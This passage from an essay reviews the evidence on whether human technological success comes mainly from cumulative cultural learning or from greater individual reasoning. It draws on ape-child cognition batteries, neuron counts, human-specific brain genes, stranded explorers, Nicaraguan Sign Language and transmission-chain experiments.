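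The later growth in brain size does not answer Whiten's question, because the simulation assumes that a larger brain is better at every kind of learning. If evolution had improved only the abilities used for copying, people could have come to depend on a huge stock of knowledge while remaining ordinary at working things out alone. Whether culture raised general intelligence depends on how much the skills for absorbing knowledge overlap with those for producing it. Truskanov and Prat's argument suggests some overlap, since a learner who adjusts a technique until it works is both copying and solving a problem.

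### A sharp threshold without a sharp change in the brain

In two hypothetical species of ape, each young ape has two adults to learn a skill from. Learners succeed 48 per cent of the time in the first species and 52 per cent in the second. Under the model behind the fidelity table, the skill disappears from the first species but lasts indefinitely among 15 per cent of the second. A psychologist testing the animals one at a time would need about 2,450 trials per species to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Crossing the threshold therefore changes what a species can do over many generations without making any individual ape noticeably cleverer.

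This makes a sudden rise in human capability weaker evidence of a sudden change in individual reasoning. Such a change is still possible, because a leap in general intelligence would also have improved copying and could have carried a species over the same threshold. The models are equally compatible with other causes, such as better memory, greater tolerance between neighbours or a third adult to learn from. Hanson's view that human ancestors became just good enough at copying, with little immediate change in their abilities, is one account of how they crossed the threshold.

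Crossing one threshold would not be enough to produce civilisation. Skills with more steps need more accurate copying or more people to sustain them, so a species that improved slowly would become able to keep one kind of skill after another. Early stone-tool makers, for example, may have passed the threshold for striking flakes while remaining far below the one for smelting copper. A faster rise needs feedback, such as better tools that help feed a larger population, which can then sustain still better tools.

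## How individual humans compare with other apes

Cumulative culture could have started with better copying alone, or with a rise in general intelligence that improved copying along with everything else. Tests of young children and living apes help distinguish these possibilities. If humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others, children should do much better than apes on social tasks but about as well on tasks that involve only objects. If humans differ in general intelligence, children should do better on both.

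### The 2007 test battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions with 16 tasks. They favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from others, and that people's wider abilities grow from those skills. They tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10, all living in sanctuaries or a care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years from starting school.

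Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world. Subjects had to keep track of a reward while the experimenter swapped cups around, choose the larger of two amounts, or tell from a rattle which cup held something. The other six were social, and included copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube, following a person's gaze, and working out what somebody was trying and failing to do. The average scores were:

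| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The totals, which appear to strongly favor the cultural intelligence hypothesis, depend heavily on two tasks. Learning from a demonstration was tested in only three trials, yet it accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks. This result is still important because copying is the ability that matters most in models of cumulative culture, but it is narrower than a general superiority in dealing with others.

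In the physical tests, chimpanzees matched the children on causality only because of one task, in which each subject had a single chance to rake in a reward with a stick. About 74 per cent of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of children. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63 per cent.

Guessing also hides part of this difference. The rattle task used two cups, so a subject who guessed would be right half the time. If subjects guess whenever they do not know, the share of trials on which they do know is twice their score minus 100 per cent. This correction lowers the children's score from 85 to 70 per cent and the chimpanzees' from 61 to 22 per cent. The same correction for the task about a person's intentions gives 70 and 18 per cent, so the children's lead was nearly as large in the rattle task as in the intentions task.

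Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That difference would be broader than the one they proposed, and closer to the view that humans have a special capacity for relational reasoning. The children may instead have taken the adult's shaking of the cup as a hint. The battery is good evidence against a uniform human advantage at age two and a half, but weaker evidence that children of that age reason about causes as chimpanzees do.

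### Age, upbringing and human testers

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes differed in much more than species. By their account, the apes took the tests in cages and the children did not, and the researchers recruited and tested the two groups differently. The children were also only two years old, while most of the apes were far older.

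*Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) addressed the problem of age by comparing 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were already ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones. By four, they were ahead on both, while the apes' physical scores had hardly changed. The early social lead and its later spread to other abilities both fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis. However, a large brain that takes longer to mature might also produce a growing advantage on physical tasks, with or without culture.

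Upbringing is a more serious difficulty. Unlike most captive apes, a German toddler has watched people point at things and hand them over every day of its life. *The role of socio-communicative rearing environments* (Russell, Lyn and colleagues, 2011) compared apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that people had raised in a rich social and communicative setting. The human-raised apes did better, especially on communication, and scored close to the children in the 2007 study. Leavens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on pointing in which the only two apes with a humanlike upbringing did about as well as the children. Such apes are few, but these results suggest that experience explains a good part of the gap in communication.

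The other differences weaken the comparison less. A cage should make it harder to follow both a moving cup and a pointing finger, yet chimpanzees followed swapped cups at least as well as the children did. Unfair testing explains the pattern of scores only if it put the chimpanzees at a greater disadvantage on social tasks, and their upbringing may well have done that.

Herrmann and colleagues considered whether apes simply relate badly to human testers. They note that the apes were bolder than the children towards new people and objects, and that in earlier studies it made no significant difference whether an ape's partner was a human or another ape. Even so, the tests may have missed some of what apes understand. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews 25 years of research showing that apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, and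 use this to their advantage when competing. In some of the battery's tasks, a person instead helps by showing where food is, which apes may have little reason to expect.

The battery also distinguishes poorly between other species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose brains are much smaller than those of apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on space and causality, but the difference in causality came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. The macaques did better than both apes in the tasks on other minds, mostly by looking up when a person did. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that eight hand-raised ravens performed about as well as adult apes. Perhaps monkeys, apes and ravens are similar in these respects and only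 humans have moved far ahead in social skills. But the social tasks may also be too hard for animals, and some of the physical ones too easy, to reveal differences in general ability.

Individual apes' scores do not seem to be mostly chance. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, gave 43 apes a set of five tasks every two weeks for about a year and a half. After they allowed for measurement error, stable differences between individuals explained more than three quarters of the variation. But the scores of two groups of chimpanzees at the same zoo varied largely independently of each other, and apes that had spent more of their lives in research did better. Chimpanzees from a few sanctuaries may therefore be an unreliable guide to the species.

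### The three-stage puzzle box

The subjects of the 2007 battery worked alone with an experimenter, so it did not test what a group might achieve together. In 2012 Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*). Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button allowed the door to slide further and release a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

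| Group | Number | Time with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 4 | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in the first year, 18 in the second | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The chimpanzees could smell the grapes and evidently wanted them. Some poked stalks through the holes in the doors, and in all 29 such attempts they were trying to reach the best food available. In four further groups, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages so that others could watch her, but this helped very little. The chimpanzees did learn the first stage from one another.

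Dean and colleagues saw children teach one another 23 times, always with spoken instructions such as telling another child to push a button, and give away a sticker 215 times. They saw no comparable teaching and no gifts among the animals. Only the children repeated the action they had just seen more often than they did something else. Of the 15 children who reached the last stage, 9 had received teaching, 11 had mostly copied and 11 had received gifts, and all 15 had at least one of these forms of support. Seven of the eight children who never solved the first stage had none.

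Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity made the children's progress possible. They doubt that a hidden factor explains the link between this support and success, because one child teaches or gives and another benefits. However, according to AFP's *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and a fellow commentator thought unmeasured factors might explain the differences both between species and between children. The group could be one such factor, since the 15 successful children came from only five of the eight groups. Once one child in a group has solved the box, the others have a solution to copy, a possible teacher and more stickers to receive. Some of the support could therefore be a result of success in the group as well as a cause of it.

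The experiment also didn't test what children could do alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, and found that children can reach the final stage without social support. Since one child could invent the solution, solving the box was not cumulative culture in the strict sense. Some of the evidence now also favours a general difference in ability, because children working alone could do what only one of 33 chimpanzees managed in 30 hours. This comparison is not entirely fair either, because children grow up surrounded by buttons and dials.

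The choice of rewards may explain some of the generosity. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether children would have been as easy-going if they had been working for sweets. She adds that chimpanzees can imitate and help one another, and that there is suggestive evidence that they teach when cracking nuts. The puzzle-box experiment shows convincingly that small children teach and share spontaneously, which would help a population keep its skills. It is weaker evidence that these habits enabled the children to solve the problem.

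### Memory and the breadth of the human advantage

Supporters of a general difference can point to Cantlon and Piantadosi's review, in which people beat other animals on nearly every simple task. In the 2007 battery, however, chimpanzees beat the children at following swapped cups and at adding quantities. Wobber and colleagues found that the human advantage on physical tasks appears between the ages of two and four, which largely reconciles these results. Humans therefore do have a broad lead, but it develops during years when children are learning a great deal from other people.

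A chimpanzee also did better than people on one famous task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) showed five numerals scattered across a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares that the subject had to touch in numerical order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80 per cent right even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly to look around the screen. University students were about as accurate as Ayumu at 650 milliseconds but fell to around 40 per cent at 210 milliseconds.

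However, Ayumu had practised with numerals for years, unlike the students. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people became as accurate as Ayumu after extensive practice. The earlier comparison was therefore unfair in the opposite direction from those Leavens and colleagues describe, because the ape had more relevant experience. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. They show that at least one chimpanzee could hold five positions and their order in mind, which counts against any theory that apes can manage only two or three items, whatever the kind of item.

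A quick glance at a screen is also a poor test of the memory people use in reasoning, where they must keep updating what they hold in mind. *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents* (Völter, Mundry and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing this kind of memory. Thirteen chimpanzees searched boxes for food, with a pause after each choice, and had to remember which boxes they had already tried. Some remembered at least their last four choices, and competing information made them forget, as it does people. Chimpanzees therefore seem to have the same sort of working memory as humans. If humans can simply hold more, the difference is one of degree, as the information-capacity theory predicts.

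### A general factor in animals

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical quantity called *g*, which typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores. If only humans had a general problem-solving faculty, one might expect other animals to show no such pattern.

Several species show a general factor of intelligence. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews studies of mice in which a single factor usually explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in performance. A mouse's score on this factor also predicts how efficiently it searches a complex maze and whether it can work out the meaning of a new item by elimination. The evidence from apes is less consistent. Two studies that combined several primate species found no general factor. When Herrmann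 and colleagues re-analysed their 2007 data, they found two factors in chimpanzees and three in children, one of them social, but no general factor in either. Human intelligence tests nearly always produce a general factor, so its absence in the children may reflect the test battery, which includes social tasks that intelligence tests usually omit.

In *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), Hopkins and colleagues did find a general factor in the scores of 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks from a modified version of the battery. The results were stable when they tested 86 of the animals again two years later. Genetic differences explained about half of the variation in this factor. Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* points out that the factor covered only 23.6 per cent of the variation in test scores, so its genetic part accounts for about 13 per cent of the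 total. The figure of one half had led newspapers to report that genes determine how clever a chimpanzee is.

A general factor can arise without a general faculty, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose a mind has many small, independent abilities, and each task uses a random half of them. Any two tasks will share about half of the abilities they use, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With 13 such tasks, a single factor would explain 54 per cent of the variation, more than twice as much as in the chimpanzees. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, similarly call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait".

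A factor that explains differences among chimpanzees may not explain the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Fitter people both run and cycle faster than others, but cyclists are faster than runners because they have bicycles. Language or teaching could similarly explain why humans outperform chimpanzees. Comparisons between species are more relevant, and Burkart and colleagues describe one that covered 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of problem involving objects. A single factor predicted 85 per cent of the species' rankings, great apes ranked highest, and species with larger brains tended to score higher. This supports a continuous scale of general ability, although the study did not include humans.

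Burkart and colleagues see general and social intelligence as compatible. They argue that selection for social learning also improves individual learning, because a young animal that learns from others still has to practise and experiment until it masters the skill. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines*, find this explanation of limited use, because a good theory should account for general intelligence in every species that has it. If chimpanzees and mice have some general intelligence, it did not first appear in humans, which counts against a yes-or-no threshold that only humans have crossed. Humans could still have far more general intelligence than other species.

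### Neuron counts

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way of counting brain cells by dissolving tissue into an even suspension and counting the nuclei in small samples. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2009) used this method on the brains of four men. It reported an average of 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. About 16 billion of them were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer, which is important for much of perception, planning and language. In rodents, neurons become larger and more spread out as brains grow, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

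*Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method and estimated 3.7 billion neurons in half of one chimpanzee's cortex. The whole cortex would then have about 7.4 billion, a little less than half the human number. These counts favour a broad increase in capacity, since they show nothing unusual about the human brain except its size. But they don't measure how the neurons connect, and a change in wiring that made children attend closely to others would not alter the total.

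Having more cortical neurons is also not enough to make an animal reason as people do. Mortensen, Pasgaard and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans. Whales have no hands and cannot light fires, so their lack of technology is weak evidence about their intelligence. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that 16 billion cortical neurons, about the human number, would be enough in any animal.

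### Genes found only in humans

Much of the human increase in neurons comes from changes in how the brain grows before birth. Progenitor cells can make either more progenitors or neurons, so the longer they multiply, the larger the cortex becomes. Geneticists have found several human genes, absent in chimpanzees, that affect this process.

The best known of these genes, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was duplicated. In *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion*, Florio, Albert and colleagues (2015) added it to mouse embryos. The embryos produced more progenitor cells, and in some the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice*, Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues (2021) raised mice with the gene to adulthood and found that they had a larger cortex and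 more flexible memories. This is some of the most direct evidence that a single human gene can improve a fairly general mental ability, but it comes from an animal whose brain is very unlike an ape's.

NOTCH2NL is a group of related genes that keep progenitors multiplying for longer. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) found that one of them, NOTCH2NLB, works with another human gene, NBPF14. NOTCH2NLB increases the number of progenitors, and NBPF14 moves them on to a later stage at which they produce neurons. Small changes in the DNA that controls genes also matter. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) gave mice the human version of one stretch of this DNA, HARE5, and the mice's brains grew about 6.5 per cent larger.

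These changes affect the growth of the whole cortex, so they fit a general increase in capacity better than a specialised social skill. ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL appeared long before *Homo sapiens*, and Neanderthals also had them. Several genes each add some neurons, which is more consistent with the gradual increase in fossil skull size than with one decisive mutation.

There is a little genetic evidence about social abilities. Almost everyone alive has a version of the gene NOVA1 that researchers have not found in Neanderthals. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) put this version into mice. Pups called differently when separated from their mothers, and adult males called differently to females. The change could have helped human speech, but mouse calls are largely inborn, and the experiment could not test whether the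 human version makes anyone better at learning from others.

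## Inherited knowledge and individual reasoning in humans

Almost everyone psychologists test has had years of help from other people, so the tests cannot easily show what a human mind can do unaided. Henrich looks for evidence in what happened to explorers stranded in unfamiliar places. They had adult human brains and strong reason to use them, but nobody had taught them how to live there.

### Explorers without local knowledge

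In 1854, a party of 27 Americans led by Lieutenant Isaac Strain set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there, and soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke, they could no longer catch fish. They tried and failed to make the spears, hooks, fish traps and canoes that the Cuna used every day. After the party split up, the groups fired guns to signal to one another, but nobody heard the shots. The Cuna signalled with drums, because low notes carry further through forest. The men repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad, and most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

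Strain's men were experienced frontiersmen, and monkeys with far smaller brains lived well in the same forest. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* has many similar stories. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* points out that these expeditions consisted of strong young men with no children or old people to feed, and that organisers had often chosen them for their education and intelligence.

Henrich picked the cases to illustrate a point, however, and nobody has counted the stranded parties that managed well. Strain's men also had to experiment while they were hungry, ill and on the move, which made learning harder. The monkeys had the advantage of bodies and instincts that had evolved in such forests. Henrich guesses that people would lose a survival contest even to monkeys from somewhere else.

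### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) generalize from such cases in *The cultural niche*, arguing that no individual is clever enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat, and that people manage only because they learn from others. They argue against Pinker's view, called the cognitive niche, that people succeed mainly by reasoning about cause and effect, though they accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and working out causes.

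Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there wore five layers on their feet. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees. Their only wood was driftwood, which makes a poor bow, so they strengthened each bow by lashing a web of sinew to its back. Each of these solutions depends on several others. The sinew comes from caribou, for example, and hunting caribou takes a good bow.

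Ice trapped John Franklin's two ships off King William Island in 1846. The crews had enough food for three years and about two years to learn how to live there, but all of them died (129 men, according to Boyd's *Culture*). The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and his crew survived.

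Franklin's men had more time than Strain's, but they had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from their tinned food. The size of the expedition was probably another difficulty, since it had 129 men, while Amundsen had a crew of six. The Inuit of the region lived in small groups, in country that Boyd and colleagues call unproductive even by Arctic standards, so even skilled hunters might not have been able to feed that many men in one place.

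The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case because they were living in their own environment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fish spears but could not make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, and their numbers fell during that time. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make all three. The Polar Inuit immediately took them up again, and their population grew.

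These people had decades to think, badly needed the tools and already knew that such tools were possible, an advantage most inventors lack. There were few of them, though, and a larger population might have contained someone who could rebuild a kayak. The Polar Inuit later built broad kayaks like those of Baffin Island, and over the next half century they changed the design to a slimmer one like that of West Greenland. Whether they worked out the changes themselves or saw other people's boats, they could improve a kayak once they had one to start from.

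### Children who grew up without a language

Children who grow up apart from other people might seem to offer a purer test. A boy of about 12, later called Victor, lived in the woods of southern France until villagers caught him in 1800. A physician, Jean Itard, taught him for about five years, but Victor never learned to say more than a few words. In California, a girl known as Genie spent most of her childhood shut in one room until social workers learned of her in 1970, when she was 13. She later learned many words but never ordinary grammar.

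Children who grew up in isolation are poor evidence about culture. Nobody knows whether Victor already had a disability when he lost his family. Genie suffered hunger, violence and almost total neglect, any of which can harm a child's development. These cases fit the idea that a human brain needs other people during childhood, but they don't show how much of that need is for inherited knowledge and how much is for food, safety and affection.

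Deaf children in Nicaragua offer a better comparison, since most of their families looked after them but shared no full language with them. Until the late 1970s the children had little contact with one another and used home-made gestures with their relatives. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children began to sign to one another, and within a few years they had the beginnings of Nicaraguan Sign Language.

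The psychologist Ann Senghas and her colleagues asked signers from successive intakes to retell a cartoon in which a cat tumbles down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who described the scene with their hands showed the tumbling and the descent in a single movement, and the first intake of signers often did too. Signers who had joined later, as young children, usually made one sign for the tumbling and another for the descent, though no adult had taught them to. Separate signs are useful because signers can combine them in new ways, as speakers do with words.

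So children can add structure that was missing from what they inherited. But no child created the language alone. Deaf Nicaraguans who never met other signers kept much simpler systems of gesture, and the language developed as each intake learned from the one before. The language also seems to have changed how people reasoned. Adults from the first intake had few signs for thinking and knowing, and they were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. They improved after they learned such signs from the younger group. Some of what tests measure as individual reasoning may therefore be culturally inherited.

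### Chains of volunteers

Psychologists can study how knowledge builds up in controlled experiments by replacing the members of a small group one at a time, so that each newcomer represents a new generation. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*, had students at Stirling make paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible, or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay to stand as high as possible. The groups had four members at a time. Each person made one attempt, and everyone had the same amount of time. Later planes flew further, and later towers stood higher.

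This shows progress without any individual practice, but most people have folded a paper plane before, and a determined student could probably equal the last plane in the chain alone. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a similar experiment with baskets, in which people who worked alone also refined their designs over several attempts, apparently by reasoning about what held a load. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment with harder tasks, such as tying complicated knots, in which learners made much more progress over the generations when they could watch five predecessors instead of one.

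### Improvement without understanding

Cooks in the Americas traditionally add wood ash or burnt shells to maize. The alkali releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from the grain, preventing pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. When researchers asked cooks why they added ash, the cooks said it was their custom. Europeans took up maize without the ash. Some three million Americans later developed pellagra and up to 100,000 died, according to Slate Star Codex's review. The custom worked for people who did not understand it, but their inability to explain it may have made it easier for newcomers to leave out. Nobody recorded how the custom began, so we cannot tell whether the first cooks had a reason for it.

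Maxime Derex and three colleagues published a laboratory test of the same question in 2019. Participants rolled a wheel down a sloping track one metre long, and could move a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. The wheel spins faster when the weights are close to the hub, and starts faster when a weight is well placed high on one side. Students in Lille worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see the last two settings the previous person had tried, with their speeds. Afterwards, the student judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

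On their last attempt, the first students in the chains got the wheel down the track in about 29 seconds on average, and the fifth in about 25. The best possible time was about 23, so four handovers closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. Meanwhile, the average score on the test stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing every time would score about 3.3 on average. If the students guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answers to only about two pairs in ten.

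In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, probably because the theory led them to try fewer kinds of wheel.

Even so, the students favoured weight positions that gave the wheel a quick start, so some intuition about physics was already guiding their search.

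### Repeating the wheel experiment

Researchers in Lyon noticed that one of the test's three answers, that the two wheels would tie, was always wrong. As they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, students who expected each answer to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. That would lower scores everywhere in the chain, so it could not by itself make rising scores look flat, but with only ten questions it could make a small rise hard to detect. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, rebuilt the wheel and used longer tests without that answer. This time, understanding increased along the chains as the wheels got faster.

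Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version of the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the ten-pair test rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The researchers also marked the written theories from 0 to 4. People who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels, and the marks rose from the first person in the chain to the fourth. The fifth did worse, perhaps because they knew that nobody would read what they wrote. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

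Better theories do not clearly show better understanding either, because each participant had read the previous person's theory and could repeat it. Any two things that increase along a chain will also correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The original result therefore holds only in a weaker form. People can improve a device a good deal while understanding it badly, but no version of the experiment shows improvement by people who understood nothing. The participants also set the weights on a computer screen, and some did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them, so they are a poor model for a bowyer who has handled wood since childhood.

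The wheel has a best setting, and people can approach it by small adjustments. Much of technology did not develop that way. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of chimpanzees that bite the end of a branch to make a crude spear. With good copying, they might develop better ways of biting, but biting leaves the wood crushed and damp, which limits how sharp the point can get. To get past that limit, they would have to exploit some other natural effect. The wheel experiments tested only progress by small adjustments, and understanding may matter more for exploiting new effects.

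### Choosing whom to copy

A procedure is harder to copy than the setting of four weights, because the learner must know what to do at each step. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this with 3,450 people online. Each person had to sort six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible. If a pair was in the wrong order, the two images swapped places.

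Two methods became common. In selection sort, the person compares every image with every other in a fixed sequence, which always takes 15 comparisons. In gnome sort, they compare neighbours and, after each swap, keep moving the image back until a comparison produces no swap, then return to where they left off. Gnome sort takes about 11 comparisons on average and sometimes only five, but it is harder to explain because each step depends on the last result.

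The researchers ran 20 populations for 12 generations, starting with people who worked alone. In half the populations, but not the others, later participants could see how well earlier ones had scored before choosing whom to watch.

| How people learned | Average score (maximum 1) | Average in generations 9 to 12 | Method that came to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | – | None |
| From others, scores hidden | 0.40 | 0.43 | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations |
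| From others, scores visible | 0.49 | 0.51 | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations |

Only 13 per cent of those who worked alone came up with gnome sort. It died out in many of the populations where people could not see scores, because learners picked up the simpler method more easily. Even among people who had watched a high scorer, only 35 per cent became high scorers. At that rate, a high scorer needs about three learners to produce another high scorer, and the best performers had more learners when scores were visible.

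In a follow-up, people working alone had 52 tries, as many as four generations combined. They did better than people who copied without seeing scores, but worse than those who could choose. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for culture to accumulate. That describes how a good method spread in this experiment, but someone first had to find the method, and a learner who watched it had to work out the rule behind the moves.

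### The case for technical reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, think most researchers have focused on social learning and neglected technical reasoning, the ability that makes social learning worthwhile. Technical reasoning is about the physical properties of objects, and people usually cannot put it into words. Someone who has cut a tomato knows that the blade must be harder and sharper than the thing it cuts, and can apply this to a saw and a plank. Osiurak and Reynaud agree with Boyd and colleagues that nobody could work out everything needed to live in a given place. But they argue that anyone can grasp each piece, and that without technical reasoning a person surrounded by good tools would learn nothing from them.

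Part of their evidence comes from patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Those who have trouble with familiar tools tend to have trouble with unfamiliar ones too, and the damage repeatedly includes a small area of the left parietal lobe called PF. In healthy people, PF is active both when they think about using a tool and when they watch someone else use one. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* extends this finding to watching people make tools or teach toolmaking. Osiurak and Reynaud also cite experiments in which chains of ten people built wire towers or paper planes. The learners' technical reasoning predicted progress along the chain better than any other measure, including their skill at understanding other minds. This held whether they had watched their predecessors or talked to them.

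The brain evidence makes it hard to treat copying and reasoning as separate abilities, and *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* argues that reproducing another person's use of a tool already requires some causal understanding. The chain experiments have limited generality, because reasoning well about objects helps people build towers but would help them less in learning which berries are poisonous. None of this is evidence for a threshold of general intelligence. Osiurak and Reynaud hold that technical reasoning applies only to the physical world and depends on different parts of the brain from the abstract reasoning in intelligence tests.

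*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) tested whether reasoning can produce what looks like accurate copying. Participants received only partial or degraded information about their predecessors' wheels. The wheels still improved, understanding increased, and the designs became more alike over the generations. If learners can work out a missing detail, a design can survive even when nobody copies it exactly. This should work best where there is one good answer, as with the wheel. Reasoning about physics would not restore a forgotten word, or lead a cook who had never heard of vitamins to put the ash back in the maize.

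### Whether one can replace the other

A learner who can copy has less need to invent, so within one lifetime each can partly replace the other. An arrow from Tierra del Fuego helps show why the relation is different over generations. Henrich counts 14 steps, seven tools and six materials in making one. Suppose every step has to be right, a learner copies each correctly 90 per cent of the time, and anyone who doesn't know a step has an even chance of working it out.

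| What the learner relies on | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a working arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 50% | 0.006% |
| Copying alone | 90% | 23% |
| Copying, with reasoning to fill the gaps | 95% | 49% |

The figures are invented, and a real arrow may still fly if one step is missed. But they illustrate how the same reasoning ability can be almost useless to a stranded explorer and still double an apprentice's chance of making a working arrow. The gain shrinks as copying improves. If learners copied each step with 99 per cent accuracy, reasoning would raise that chance only from 87 to 93 per cent.

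The effect on a whole population could be larger, because when each learner has two people to copy, the same rise from 90 to 95 per cent roughly doubles the length of the skills that can persist. A species that became somewhat better at reasoning about objects might therefore keep much more complicated traditions, even if none of its members could invent them alone.

Exact copying may fail when circumstances change, and *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people then often need to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it. If the usual wood runs out, for example, they need to know what it was for to choose a substitute. People who carried their traditions from tropical Africa into the Arctic must have faced this problem many times, and they could not have learned what to change by copying alone.

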